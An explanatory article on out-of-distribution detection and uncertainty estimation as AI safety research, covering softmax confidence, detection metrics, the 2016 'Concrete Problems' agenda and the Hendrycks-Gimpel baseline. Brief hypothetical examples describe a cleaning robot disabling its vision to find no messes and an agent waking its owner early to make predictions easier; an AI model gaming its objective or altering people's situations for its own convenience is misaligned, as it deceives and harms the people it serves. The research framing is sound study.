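# Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation as AI Safety Research

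## What it means for a model to fail on unfamiliar data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and uncertainty estimation are areas of machine learning research that deal with what happens when a trained model is given data unlike its training data. OOD detection aims to recognise such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can take over. Uncertainty estimation aims to give a reliable figure for how likely each prediction is to be wrong. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should alert the driver and hand over control when it encounters a scene or object that was not in its training data.

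From about 2016, some researchers presented this work as a contribution to AI safety. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) wrote in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that estimating when a model is in error is of great concern to that field. But many people in AI safety work on alignment, which means making an AI system try to do what its designers or users intend. They worry that a highly capable system could pursue some other goal and, in the worst case, cause harm comparable to human extinction. Such a system might make no prediction errors. However, one form of this worry, goal misgeneralization, also starts from a change in the data. In these cases, an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal.

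### Distributions, logits and softmax

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers train it on examples with known answers, then measure its accuracy on a test set that they kept out of training. The usual theory treats both sets as random draws from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of inputs and answers. Yang and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. As long as it holds, accuracy on the test set is a good guide to accuracy in use.

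Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It occurs, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner or someone uploads a selfie to an app that classifies food. The model's test score then guarantees very little about its performance, and an ordinary classifier gives no sign that the data has changed.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into three classes, cat, dog and horse. For each photograph, the last layer of the network produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each of the results by their sum.

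| Class | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 66% |
| Dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 24% |
| Horse | 0.1 | 1.11 | 10% |

The classifier outputs "cat". The 66% is its maximum softmax probability (MSP), which users commonly read as the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the exponential makes this number very sensitive to the logits. If the cat logit rises from 2 to 4 while the others stay the same, the probability of "cat" rises from 66% to 93%.

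Softmax also cannot answer "none of these", because its probabilities must sum to one over the listed classes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 10 from every logit in the table leaves them at 66%, 24% and 10%, even though all three classes now score far lower. The closest softmax can come to giving no answer is an even three-way split, and training on cats, dogs and horses gives the network no particular reason to produce one for a photograph of a teapot. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a general drawback of machine learning models that they return a prediction for every input, however poor the basis for it.

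### Blurred dogs and aeroplanes

Different kinds of unfamiliar input call for different responses. Covariate shift, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it, is a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the distribution of labels for any given input unchanged. A blurred photograph of a dog still has a correct label, which a good classifier should find. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were absent from training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Both available labels are wrong, so getting better at telling cats from dogs would not help the classifier.

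*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent. A driving system trained in daylight faces a semantic shift when it encounters its first bicycle. At night it faces a covariate shift, and its developers should expect it to perform worse even if it sees only familiar categories. If it encounters its first bicycle at night, it faces both.

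Most research on OOD detection focuses on unknown classes and leaves covariate shift to a separate literature on robustness, but this division is not fixed. Yang and colleagues give the example of medical imaging, where a hospital may want a model to reject any image that differs from its training data, even if the model covers the diagnosis. They therefore also define the task as detecting inputs to which a model cannot or should not generalise, so what counts as out-of-distribution depends on the application.

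Li and colleagues see a conflict between the two aims. Engineers design image networks so that the output stays the same when an object moves across the frame or the picture gets noisier. The more stable the output is, the less it can show whether the picture was noisy. A detector that uses the classifier's probabilities to spot covariate shift therefore relies on differences that the classifier is designed to remove. The objection applies less to a separate detector that examines the image directly, which Hendrickx and colleagues also describe.

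### Three abilities that can come apart

A model can cope well with unfamiliar data by staying accurate under distribution shift, by estimating how likely its answer is to be wrong, or by flagging an input as foreign. A model that is good at one of these is not necessarily good at the others, as the following invented example shows. Three cat-dog classifiers each receive 100 blurred photographs of pets and 100 photographs of aeroplanes.

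| Classifier | Blurred pets classified correctly | Average confidence on blurred pets | Aeroplanes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 99% | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60% | 0 |
| C | 60 | 99% | 100 |

Classifier A is the most accurate, but it makes ten errors where its confidence implies one. B mislabels 40 pets, and its confidence leads the user to expect about that many errors. However, B is as confident on aeroplanes as on clear photographs of cats, so the user gets no warning about them. C has a separate detector that stops every aeroplane, but C mislabels pets as often as B does and gives no warning of those errors.

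B is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration alone can be worthless. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model can be perfectly calibrated by returning the overall class frequencies for every input. If half the photographs show cats, such a model gives 50% each time and is right half the time, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the easy photographs from the hard ones. Statisticians have scoring rules that measure this ability as well as calibration.

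### How researchers score a detector

An OOD detector gives each input a score. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), with low confidence taken as a sign that the input is OOD. Someone must then choose the threshold below which inputs are flagged. Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors because OOD inputs may be rare, in which case a detector that never flags anything would be right nearly every time.

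Researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. This area is the chance that the detector scores a random foreign input as more anomalous than a random normal one. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

Suppose a classifier's confidence is 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60 on four normal photographs, and 0.92, 0.70 and 0.50 on three foreign ones. Pairing each normal photograph with each foreign one gives twelve pairs. The foreign photograph at 0.92 has lower confidence than two of the normal ones, the one at 0.70 has lower confidence than three, and the one at 0.50 has lower confidence than all four. The detector therefore orders nine of the twelve pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 75%.

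The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, fixes the threshold instead. "Positive" here means normal, so the threshold must let at least 95% of normal inputs through. The FPR95 is the share of foreign inputs that also get through. With only four normal photographs, 95% means all four, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60. Two of the three foreign photographs then pass, which gives an FPR95 of 67%. The rate is this high largely because of one difficult normal photograph, which scored 0.60. A threshold of 0.90 would let only one foreign photograph through, but it would wrongly flag that normal one.

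Neither number accounts for how often foreign inputs occur. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are foreign, a threshold that passes 95% of the normal ones still raises about 500 false alarms. Even if the detector catches all 10 foreign inputs, about 98% of its alarms are false. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the proportion of foreign inputs.

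Li and colleagues used both measures to show how much estimating error and detecting foreign inputs can differ in practice. They worked with ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of the photographs contain objects from several classes, so a model has good reason to be unsure which label to give, even though the picture is normal. Confidence-based detectors reached an AUROC of only about 60% when separating these photographs from images of unknown classes. The researchers had deliberately selected hard cases, and the same detectors did better on ImageNet as a whole. But the detectors also missed most foreign images on average, with a mean FPR95 above 60% across 14 models and several foreign datasets. The researchers argue that uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about whether any label applies.

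### Noise and ignorance

Uncertainty about the label can come from noise or chance in the data (aleatoric uncertainty) or from the model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. The difference may not matter to a system that has to answer immediately, but it matters a good deal when the system can defer to a person or its developers can collect more data.

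The most common way to measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty compares several models that all fit the training data. It uses entropy, a measure of spread that equals one bit for an even split between two classes and zero for certainty. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of their individual entropies. The remainder is the epistemic part, which measures how much the models disagree. If two networks each give a photograph even odds of showing a cat or a dog, the total is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network is certain of "cat" and the other is certain of "dog", the averaged prediction is still an even split and the total is still one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

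This scheme is popular, but researchers dispute its foundations. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, object that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several distinct quantities. In particular, disagreement between models is only an estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove, and the estimate can be poor. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a case like the two certain but opposed networks. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum in this case if it means disagreement, but close to zero if it depends on how many plausible models remain, since only two are left.

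*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (June 2026) goes further, proving that no classification of uncertainty can both equate the epistemic part with the disagreement term and define it as the part that vanishes with more training data. The proof constructs a case in which the answer depends on a hidden quantity that cannot be inferred from ordinary data. More of that data never reduces the uncertainty, though a single observation of a different kind eliminates it. Similarly, someone could read any number of Swahili books that don't contain "kichwa" and still need the dictionary to learn what it means.

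Inputs from classes absent from the training data raise a similar difficulty. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, all plausible models would converge and epistemic uncertainty would disappear, so it could not be used to detect a photograph of an aeroplane. No real dataset reaches that limit, but in their small experiment with three classes (aeroplane, dog and truck), detection got worse as the training set grew.

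### Roots before 2015

Much of this is older than deep learning. Hendrickx and colleagues trace classifiers with a reject option, meaning the option to give no answer, back to 1970 and the work of Chow and Hellman. Under Chow's rule, if the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for referring the case to a person, the classifier should answer only when its top probability is at least 90%, because below that the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for referral. The photograph with a 66% chance of showing a cat would go to a person. The rule assumes that the probabilities are correct, and they may not be for an unfamiliar input. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, addressed the probabilities themselves with a Bayesian approach, which keeps a distribution over possible settings of a network's weights instead of a single setting. MacKay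 used this distribution to derive error bars on the network's output. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, estimated how densely the training data covered each region of the input space, treated inputs from sparse regions as novel, and tested the procedure on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe how related work on anomaly detection and open-set recognition developed largely in isolation. The term "OOD detection" dates only from 2017, according to Yang and colleagues.

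## The 2016 proposal that made distribution shift a safety problem

In June 2016, six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which listed five safety problems they considered ready for experiments. One of these was distribution shift. The researchers argued that a model that fails silently on unfamiliar data could cause harm, and they drew on methods that statisticians, econometricians and engineers had developed for other purposes.

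### Accidents instead of superintelligence

Amodei and colleagues limit themselves to accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. They treat deliberate misuse and attacks by outsiders as separate topics. Their running example is an imaginary robot that cleans offices. Its designers might give it the wrong objective, so that it knocks over a vase to finish sooner, or disables its vision so that it finds no messes. They might know the right objective but be unable to check often enough whether the robot is meeting it, since people don't want to answer a question about every stray object on the floor. The robot could also do harm with a correct objective, because of how it learned. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet as an experiment, or clean a factory with methods that are only safe in an office.

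Only the factory case involves distribution shift. The robot would behave well in the factory if it had perfect beliefs about it, whereas a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Separating the two problems lets researchers study shift without first solving the problem of wrong objectives. It also leaves that problem to other research, and critics later questioned how much reliability work reduces the largest risks.

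Much of the public discussion of AI safety in 2016 concerned superintelligent systems, the subject of a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes work on existential safety before 2014 as largely theoretical. Amodei and colleagues thought accidents could be discussed productively without extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They expected experiments on current systems to help with both short-term and long-term risks. They warned that even small accidents could cause a justified loss of trust in automation, and they didn't dismiss larger ones, though they called them harder to gauge. They expected the problems to grow as systems became more autonomous, because a person can ignore a bad recommendation but may have no chance to correct a machine that controls an industrial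 process.

### Training on one distribution and deploying on another

The section on distribution shift describes developers who train a model on one distribution, p₀, and deploy it on another, p\*. The developers have many labelled examples from p₀ but few or none from p\*. Amodei and colleagues want the model to "perform reasonably" on p\*, meaning that it should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

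Most of the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concern the lack of warning more than the error itself. A speech recognition system trained on clean recordings does very poorly on noisy ones but often remains highly confident, as some of the six researchers who wrote the paper had seen in their own work. A medical classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it. A cleaning robot that has never encountered an office pet might try to wash it with soap. An agent that manages a power grid might wrongly conclude that a region is short of electricity, send more and overload the grid. A safety check that relies on a trained model, such as one that judges whether the route ahead is clear, can fail in the same way.

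### Reweighting the training data

One approach assumes covariate shift, meaning that p₀(y|x) = p\*(y|x), where x is the input, y is the correct answer, p₀ is the training distribution and p\* is the distribution in use. Developers can then weight each training example by p\*(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs that are common in use but rare in training count for more. Multiplying p₀(x) by this weight gives p\*(x), so the weighted average error on the training distribution equals the ordinary average error on p\*. Developers can also use the weights to retrain the model for the new conditions.

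Suppose a driving system has 1,000 labelled photographs, only ten of them taken at night, but its developers expect to use it as often at night as by day.

| Condition | Share in training | Share in use | Weight per photograph | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 99% | 50% | 0.505 | 500 |
| Night | 1% | 50% | 50 | 500 |

The ten night photographs now carry half the total weight. A mistake on one of them raises the estimated error rate by five percentage points, while a mistake on a daytime photograph raises it by about 0.05. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the 1,000 weighted photographs are equivalent to about 40 unweighted ones. If there were no night photographs, calculating their weight would require dividing by zero.

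Amodei and colleagues note that the variance of the estimate is very large or even infinite unless p₀ and p\* are close together. For example, if the training inputs follow a bell curve and the inputs in use follow the same curve shifted by d standard deviations, the weights still average 1, but their variance is e^(d²) − 1. That is 1.7 for a shift of one standard deviation, 54 for two and about 8,100 for three. If the curve stays centered in the same place but its variance at least doubles, the variance of the weights is infinite.

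Covariate shift is also a strong assumption, and developers can't test it without labels from p\*. If the correct answers have changed too, the reweighted estimate will be wrong, and the inputs may show no sign of the error. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to prevent silent failures.

Another approach also assumes covariate shift but does not need the weights. If the model family includes a model that is correct everywhere, that model is best on both p₀ and p\*, and the only uncertainty comes from limited data. Developers can estimate this uncertainty by training several networks on resampled versions of the data. But real model families seldom include such a model. Very flexible neural networks might come closer, though Amodei and colleagues point out that even a family containing every possible computer program would not solve the problem, because a finite dataset is only enough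 to identify programs up to a certain length.

### Modelling how the inputs arise

A generative model describes the distribution of the inputs themselves, so developers can make other assumptions about what stays the same. For example, they can assume that the frequency of each class changes while the distribution of inputs within each class does not. Suppose 80% of patients with flu have a fever, compared with 10% of other patients. In winter, a hospital finds that 45% of its patients have a fever. If the fever rate within each group hasn't changed, the hospital can work out without any flu tests that half its patients have flu, because half of 80% plus half of 10% is 45%.

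Part of this assumption can be tested without labels. If 90% of patients had a fever, no mixture of the two groups could explain it, and the hospital would know that something else had changed. However, generative methods are fragile when the model is wrong. If a new strain causes fever in only half of flu patients, a 45% fever rate means that 87.5% of patients have flu, but the hospital still calculates 50%. The test doesn't detect this error, because a 45% rate is possible under the old model.

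### Estimating error without labels

Amodei and colleagues seem more hopeful about partially specified models, which make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Their simplest example is a linear regression, y = ⟨w\*, x⟩ + v, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise v. The model assumes only that the noise averages zero for every input. That is enough to find the weights w\*, and they remain the best choice for squared error even if the distribution of inputs changes. If taxi fares follow such a formula, a model fitted mostly to short trips also works for long ones. Economists have developed many such tools, including the method of moments, which fits a model by matching averages instead of a full distribution.

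Another approach is to model only a system's errors. Unsupervised risk estimation uses unlabelled data from the new distribution to estimate how often a trained model is wrong. This might work even after a drastic change, because if the model could not give accurate answers, the estimated error would only need to be large.

One way to measure accuracy without knowing any correct answers is to assume that different predictors make their mistakes independently. Suppose three classifiers, A, B and C, sort photographs into cats and dogs. Each is as accurate on cats as on dogs and does better than guessing. Among photographs of the same animal, a mistake by one classifier doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. On unlabelled photographs, A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%.

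Two such classifiers with accuracies a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives (2a − 1)(2b − 1), so the three agreement rates become 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two figures that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of 2a − 1, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. If the weather changes and the classifiers begin to agree less often, their developers can estimate the loss of accuracy without labelling any photographs.

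The accuracy estimate depends heavily on the independence assumption. If fog leads all three classifiers to mistake the same dogs for cats, they will agree more often, and their estimated accuracy may rise while their true accuracy falls. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning researchers had done little to develop partially specified models. They also leave open whether these models can handle complex problems and whether the models' predictions would be too cautious to use.

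A more practical option is to train on many distributions in the hope that a model that performs well on all of them will also perform well on a new one. One of the six researchers behind the 2016 proposal had found that this helped with speech recognition. The next environment may not resemble the earlier ones, so developers would have to test the model on data substantially different from any of its training sets. They would probably still need a way to detect inputs too unfamiliar for the model to make good predictions.

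### What to do after an alarm

Detection is useful only if the system can respond sensibly. It could ask a person, but a speech system that has badly transcribed a long sentence may be unable to identify which part to ask about, and a self-driving car may not have time to wait for an answer. Engineers had methods for cautious control, such as reachability analysis, which keeps a system in states from which a known safe policy can recover. Amodei and colleagues knew of no work that combined these methods with detection of out-of-distribution failures.

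An agent that can act has more options than a classifier. It can move closer to a speaker in a noisy room, try a potentially dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled setting first, or practise listening to accented speech before it has to understand it. In 2016, reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards, did little of this. The paper suggests that their usual training environments were too simple to require it.

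Amodei and colleagues also borrow the idea of a contract from software engineering, where a contract specifies how a component will behave if its inputs meet stated conditions. The implicit contract of most machine learning systems is that they work if the data in use has the same distribution as the training data. This condition is difficult to check and rarely holds. A better contract would have a weaker condition. The taxi model, for instance, works as long as the fare formula stays the same, whatever the mix of trips.

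"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed an experiment in which a leading speech system would be trained on a standard dataset and then tested on noisy and accented speech. Its confidence would have to be well calibrated even where its transcriptions were poor, without any loss of performance on the original data. The paper argued that if a single method could reliably estimate its own performance on new data across speech, text and images, there would be good reason to trust it with novel inputs.

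### Grants for unknown unknowns

Parts of this agenda already had funding as AI safety research. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that it had chosen 37 research teams from nearly 300 applicants. It planned to award them about $7 million, mostly from Elon Musk; Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, contributed $1,186,000. The programme did not sharply separate reliability from alignment. It supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 proposal and whose project concerned autonomous systems with incorrect or incomplete goals.

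Percy Liang of Stanford received a recommended grant of $255,160 for a project on failure detection and robustness. The proposal, reproduced in Kumar's *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (2016), has much in common with the paper that followed. It warns that failures under changed conditions are often silent, and it proposes moment-based methods, training for a whole family of distributions, and tests that trigger a fallback when a model's assumptions break down. The project's publications include a 2016 paper on unsupervised risk estimation by Liang and Jacob Steinhardt, another of the six. In a separate paper, the team showed that, under certain modelling assumptions, a system translating questions into logical form could avoid ever giving a wrong answer by abstaining whenever it was unsure.

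Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), received a recommended $200,000 for work on anomaly detection. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) reports an early finding about conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible labels designed to contain the right one at a chosen rate. The method worked very well when every test example belonged to a known class. But when the team supplied examples from new classes, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) assigned them to known classes with very high confidence, and more training data made this worse. A deep network trained on small photographs and tested on video-game graphics showed a similar effect.

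The team later found a way to set an alarm threshold that, with high probability, catches a chosen share of unfamiliar objects, such as 99%. It requires labelled examples of known objects, an unlabelled sample from the real world, and an estimate of how much of that sample is unfamiliar. Suppose the unfamiliar share is 10%, and a certain threshold raises alarms on 14% of the sample and on 5% of known objects. Known objects make up 90% of the sample, so they account for 4.5 of the 14 percentage points. The other 9.5 points must come from unfamiliar objects, so the detector catches 95% of them and needs a lower threshold to reach 99%. The guarantee still holds if the developers overestimate the unfamiliar share. But it applies only to the mix of objects that the sample represents, and it doesn't limit false alarms.

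Dietterich presented the case for this research to the AAAI in February 2016, four months before *Concrete Problems* appeared. The published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017), distinguishes known unknowns, which a system represents as probabilities, from unknown unknowns, which its model leaves out. Dietterich argues that no system can model everything, and that a model of everything would need far too much training data anyway. Dietterich also names misspecified goals as a danger, with the example of a self-driving car that takes "as soon as possible" literally, but focuses on errors and gaps in a system's model of the world.

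One example came from Dietterich's laboratory, where researchers had trained a classifier to recognise 54 groups of stream insects. It did well on its test set, but real samples also contained leaves, twigs and other species, which it had to assign to one of the 54 groups. When the researchers rejected low-confidence predictions, the best balance they found still rejected 20% of the known insects and accepted 20% of the novel objects. Dietterich's group therefore tried a separate anomaly detector that screens each input before classification. In a test on letters of the alphabet, with A and B as the known classes, the detector did better than conformal prediction but had to reject half of the As and Bs to miss fewer than 5% of the new letters.

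### Workshops and a common vocabulary

Steinhardt, Liang and Dietterich also organised a workshop called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in June 2016, together with two MIRI researchers and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. In the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone could be confident that a system that had performed well in the past would continue to do so on novel inputs, including when the training and test data have no overlap. A second workshop followed at NIPS that December, with 29 papers. One sponsor, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, valued these events as a way to embed safety in the wider field and give researchers somewhere to publish. The series returned to ICML in 2017, and the abstract of ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists awareness of miscalibration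 alongside robustness and adaptation.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) built small simulated environments in which an agent is rewarded by a visible reward function while a hidden function measures whether it behaves as intended. An environment poses a specification problem if the two functions differ and a robustness problem if they are the same. Distribution shift is one of the robustness problems. In 2018 DeepMind's safety team added a third category, assurance, which covers monitoring and control. A system's accuracy on unfamiliar data counts as robustness, while a detector that alerts its operators fits better under assurance.

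In 2019 a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations used the three categories to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Krakovna (2019), in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, counts five papers on long-term safety or value alignment among the 35 accepted, compared with 14 on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Panellists cautioned that solutions to near-term problems might not transfer to long-term ones, even where the problems look alike. In one of the five papers, Krueger and colleagues identified a different cause of distribution shift by showing that some learning agents have an incentive to change their own inputs. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee might wake the owner early to make the prediction easier. In the setup of *Concrete Problems*, p\* is something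 that happens to a system, so the setup doesn't describe this case well.

A month later, ICML hosted a workshop on uncertainty and robustness in deep learning. ICML's 2019 workshop book lists Dietterich, Yixuan Li, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer as organisers. Google and DeepMind paid for travel awards. The announcement on the ICML (2019) workshop site calls for work on detecting out-of-distribution inputs, calibrating confidence and resisting corrupted data. It gives the needs of self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as the reasons for this work and does not mention superintelligence or alignment. By this point, researchers could work on the whole agenda without holding any view about advanced AI.

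Some people saw no reason to separate safety from ordinary engineering. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, introduced an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind by comparing AI to a bridge, whose builders do not leave its stability to a special team of "bridge not falling down engineers". The comparison suits reliability, since a car that fails in fog is a worse car, but it is less helpful for a system that works well towards the wrong goal.

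The reliability framing is still in use. In a Royal Society (2026) journal issue on safety-critical AI, safety means that a system fulfils its functional requirements and operates reliably. The European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be robust, which has revived the problem of contracts. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that general standards leave too much room for arbitrary choices unless they specify which aspect of performance must hold up and under which changes in the data.

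## The softmax baseline for detecting errors and foreign inputs

In October 2016, four months after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Dan Hendrycks of Berkeley and Kevin Gimpel of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago tested how well an ordinary classifier's outputs predict its failures. They trained standard networks on images, text and speech, and used only the maximum softmax probability (MSP) to detect failures.

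### Two tasks and one score

Hendrycks and Gimpel set two tasks, error prediction and OOD detection. In error prediction, a detector has to separate the test examples that a classifier gets right from those it gets wrong. In both tasks, the detector flags the inputs with the lowest MSP.

Error prediction worked well on images. The AUROC was 97% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and 87% for CIFAR-100 (which has a hundred classes). The digit classifier was wrong on only 1.7% of its test set, so only 1.7% of random alarms would be correct. With MSP, the area under the precision-recall curve was 48%, which means that roughly half the alarms were real errors, averaged over different thresholds. This is much better than chance but still leaves a person many false alarms to check.

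The results for foreign inputs varied more.

| Training data | Foreign inputs | Average confidence on foreign inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Scenes from the SUN dataset | 72% | 95% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| MNIST digits | Random (Gaussian) noise | 91% | 90% |
| MNIST digits | Printed letters (notMNIST) | 92% | 85% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
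| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The digit classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%, although none of its ten answers could be right. MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. Both figures are possible because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score would leave it unchanged. For example, if most digits get a confidence above 99% and most noise images get between 80% and 98%, a threshold of 98.5% separates them well, even though the confidence on noise is far too high.

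MSP can therefore be useful for ranking inputs even when it is a poor estimate of the probability that a prediction is correct. Developers have to find out what confidence is normal for their own classifier before they choose a threshold. A rule such as "trust anything above 90%" would have let most of the noise through. Correcting the probabilities themselves is called calibration.

The weblog result shows where the ranking fails. The network in this test labelled each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech, so the detector had to judge single words in context. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to newswire in style, so most words in them were probably as easy to label as words in newswire.

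Their speech experiments support the same conclusion. They mixed recordings with background noise from places such as restaurants and trains. For one network, the noise more than doubled the number of corrections that its transcriptions needed, and MSP detected the noisy recordings with an AUROC of at least 98%. This required ignoring the network's "blank" symbol, which it outputs with high confidence most of the time. A second network, with a different design, had an error rate of 29.7% on clean speech and 30.4% on distorted speech, and the AUROC of MSP was only 68% for restaurant noise and 70% for car noise. MSP seems to measure how much an input confuses the classifier, which is only partly related to how foreign the input is. That may be enough for catching mistakes, but an engineer who needs to detect a faulty microphone would want a different signal.

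### Reconstructing the input

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a detector they called an abnormality module. They attached a decoder to the classifier and trained it to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal representation. They then froze the classifier and decoder and trained a small additional network on clean and artificially distorted inputs to predict whether an input was normal, using the quality of the reconstruction and other signals.

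On the second speech network, the module raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%. It was trained on white, pink and brown noise but tested on recordings of real places, so what it learned generalized beyond the distortions in its training set. On digits, the average rose from 93% to 100%. Part of this gain is less impressive because Gaussian noise appeared in both training and testing, but the module also perfectly separated digits from printed letters, which it had not been trained on.

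The module outperformed MSP by a wide margin in these tests, but MSP became the standard baseline, probably because it is more convenient. The module needs a decoder, a second round of training and a choice of distortions, while any softmax classifier already provides MSP.

### Ordinary datasets as a test

*Concrete Problems* had proposed an experiment with a leading speech recognition system, which few laboratories could run. Hendrycks and Gimpel used data that most machine learning researchers already had. Anyone could train a classifier on one public dataset, use a second as the source of foreign inputs, and compute an AUROC. They published their code and, because networks would improve, advised other researchers to test each new detector against MSP on the same classifier rather than aim for the exact figures in the paper.

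Hendrycks and Gimpel recommended that researchers report the classifier's accuracy, because a classifier that is always wrong gets a perfect precision-recall score for detecting errors. They also recommended testing on text as well as images, since a method that works only on images may not transfer. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers about 40 methods, reports that there were hundreds of papers on OOD detection by 2023.

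Using a second dataset as the foreign one also has a drawback, because these datasets weren't designed for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular datasets because obvious artefacts made their images trivial to detect. Other datasets contain objects from the classifier's own classes, so correctly accepting those images counts as an error. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 common foreign datasets with small samples from which an earlier team had removed such images. With the best detector for each dataset, the average share of foreign images that passed as normal fell from 22.6% to 12.2% on the cleaned samples, so nearly half the apparent failures may have come from flaws in the test.

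### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Good results on a few foreign datasets don't guarantee low confidence on everything unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that no such guarantee is possible for a very common type of network. These networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. This makes the whole network piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line.

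A one-dimensional example shows the consequence. Suppose a small network classifies animals as cats or dogs by weight, after training on cats of 3 to 6 kg and dogs of 8 to 12 kg. For an animal of x kilograms, the cat logit is ½ReLU(8 − x) and the dog logit is ½ReLU(x − 6). The cat logit bends at 8 kg and the dog logit at 6 kg. Neither bends again above 8 kg, so the cat logit stays at zero and the dog logit keeps rising by 0.5 per kilogram.

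| Weight | Cat logit | Dog logit | Confidence in "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 12 kg | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 20 kg | 0 | 7 | 99.9% |
| 500 kg | 0 | 247 | 100%, to about a hundred decimal places |

The 500 kg animal may be a cow, but the network gives it higher confidence than it gives any dog in its training data. This is because the gap between the logits keeps growing with weight, and softmax confidence approaches 1 as the gap grows.

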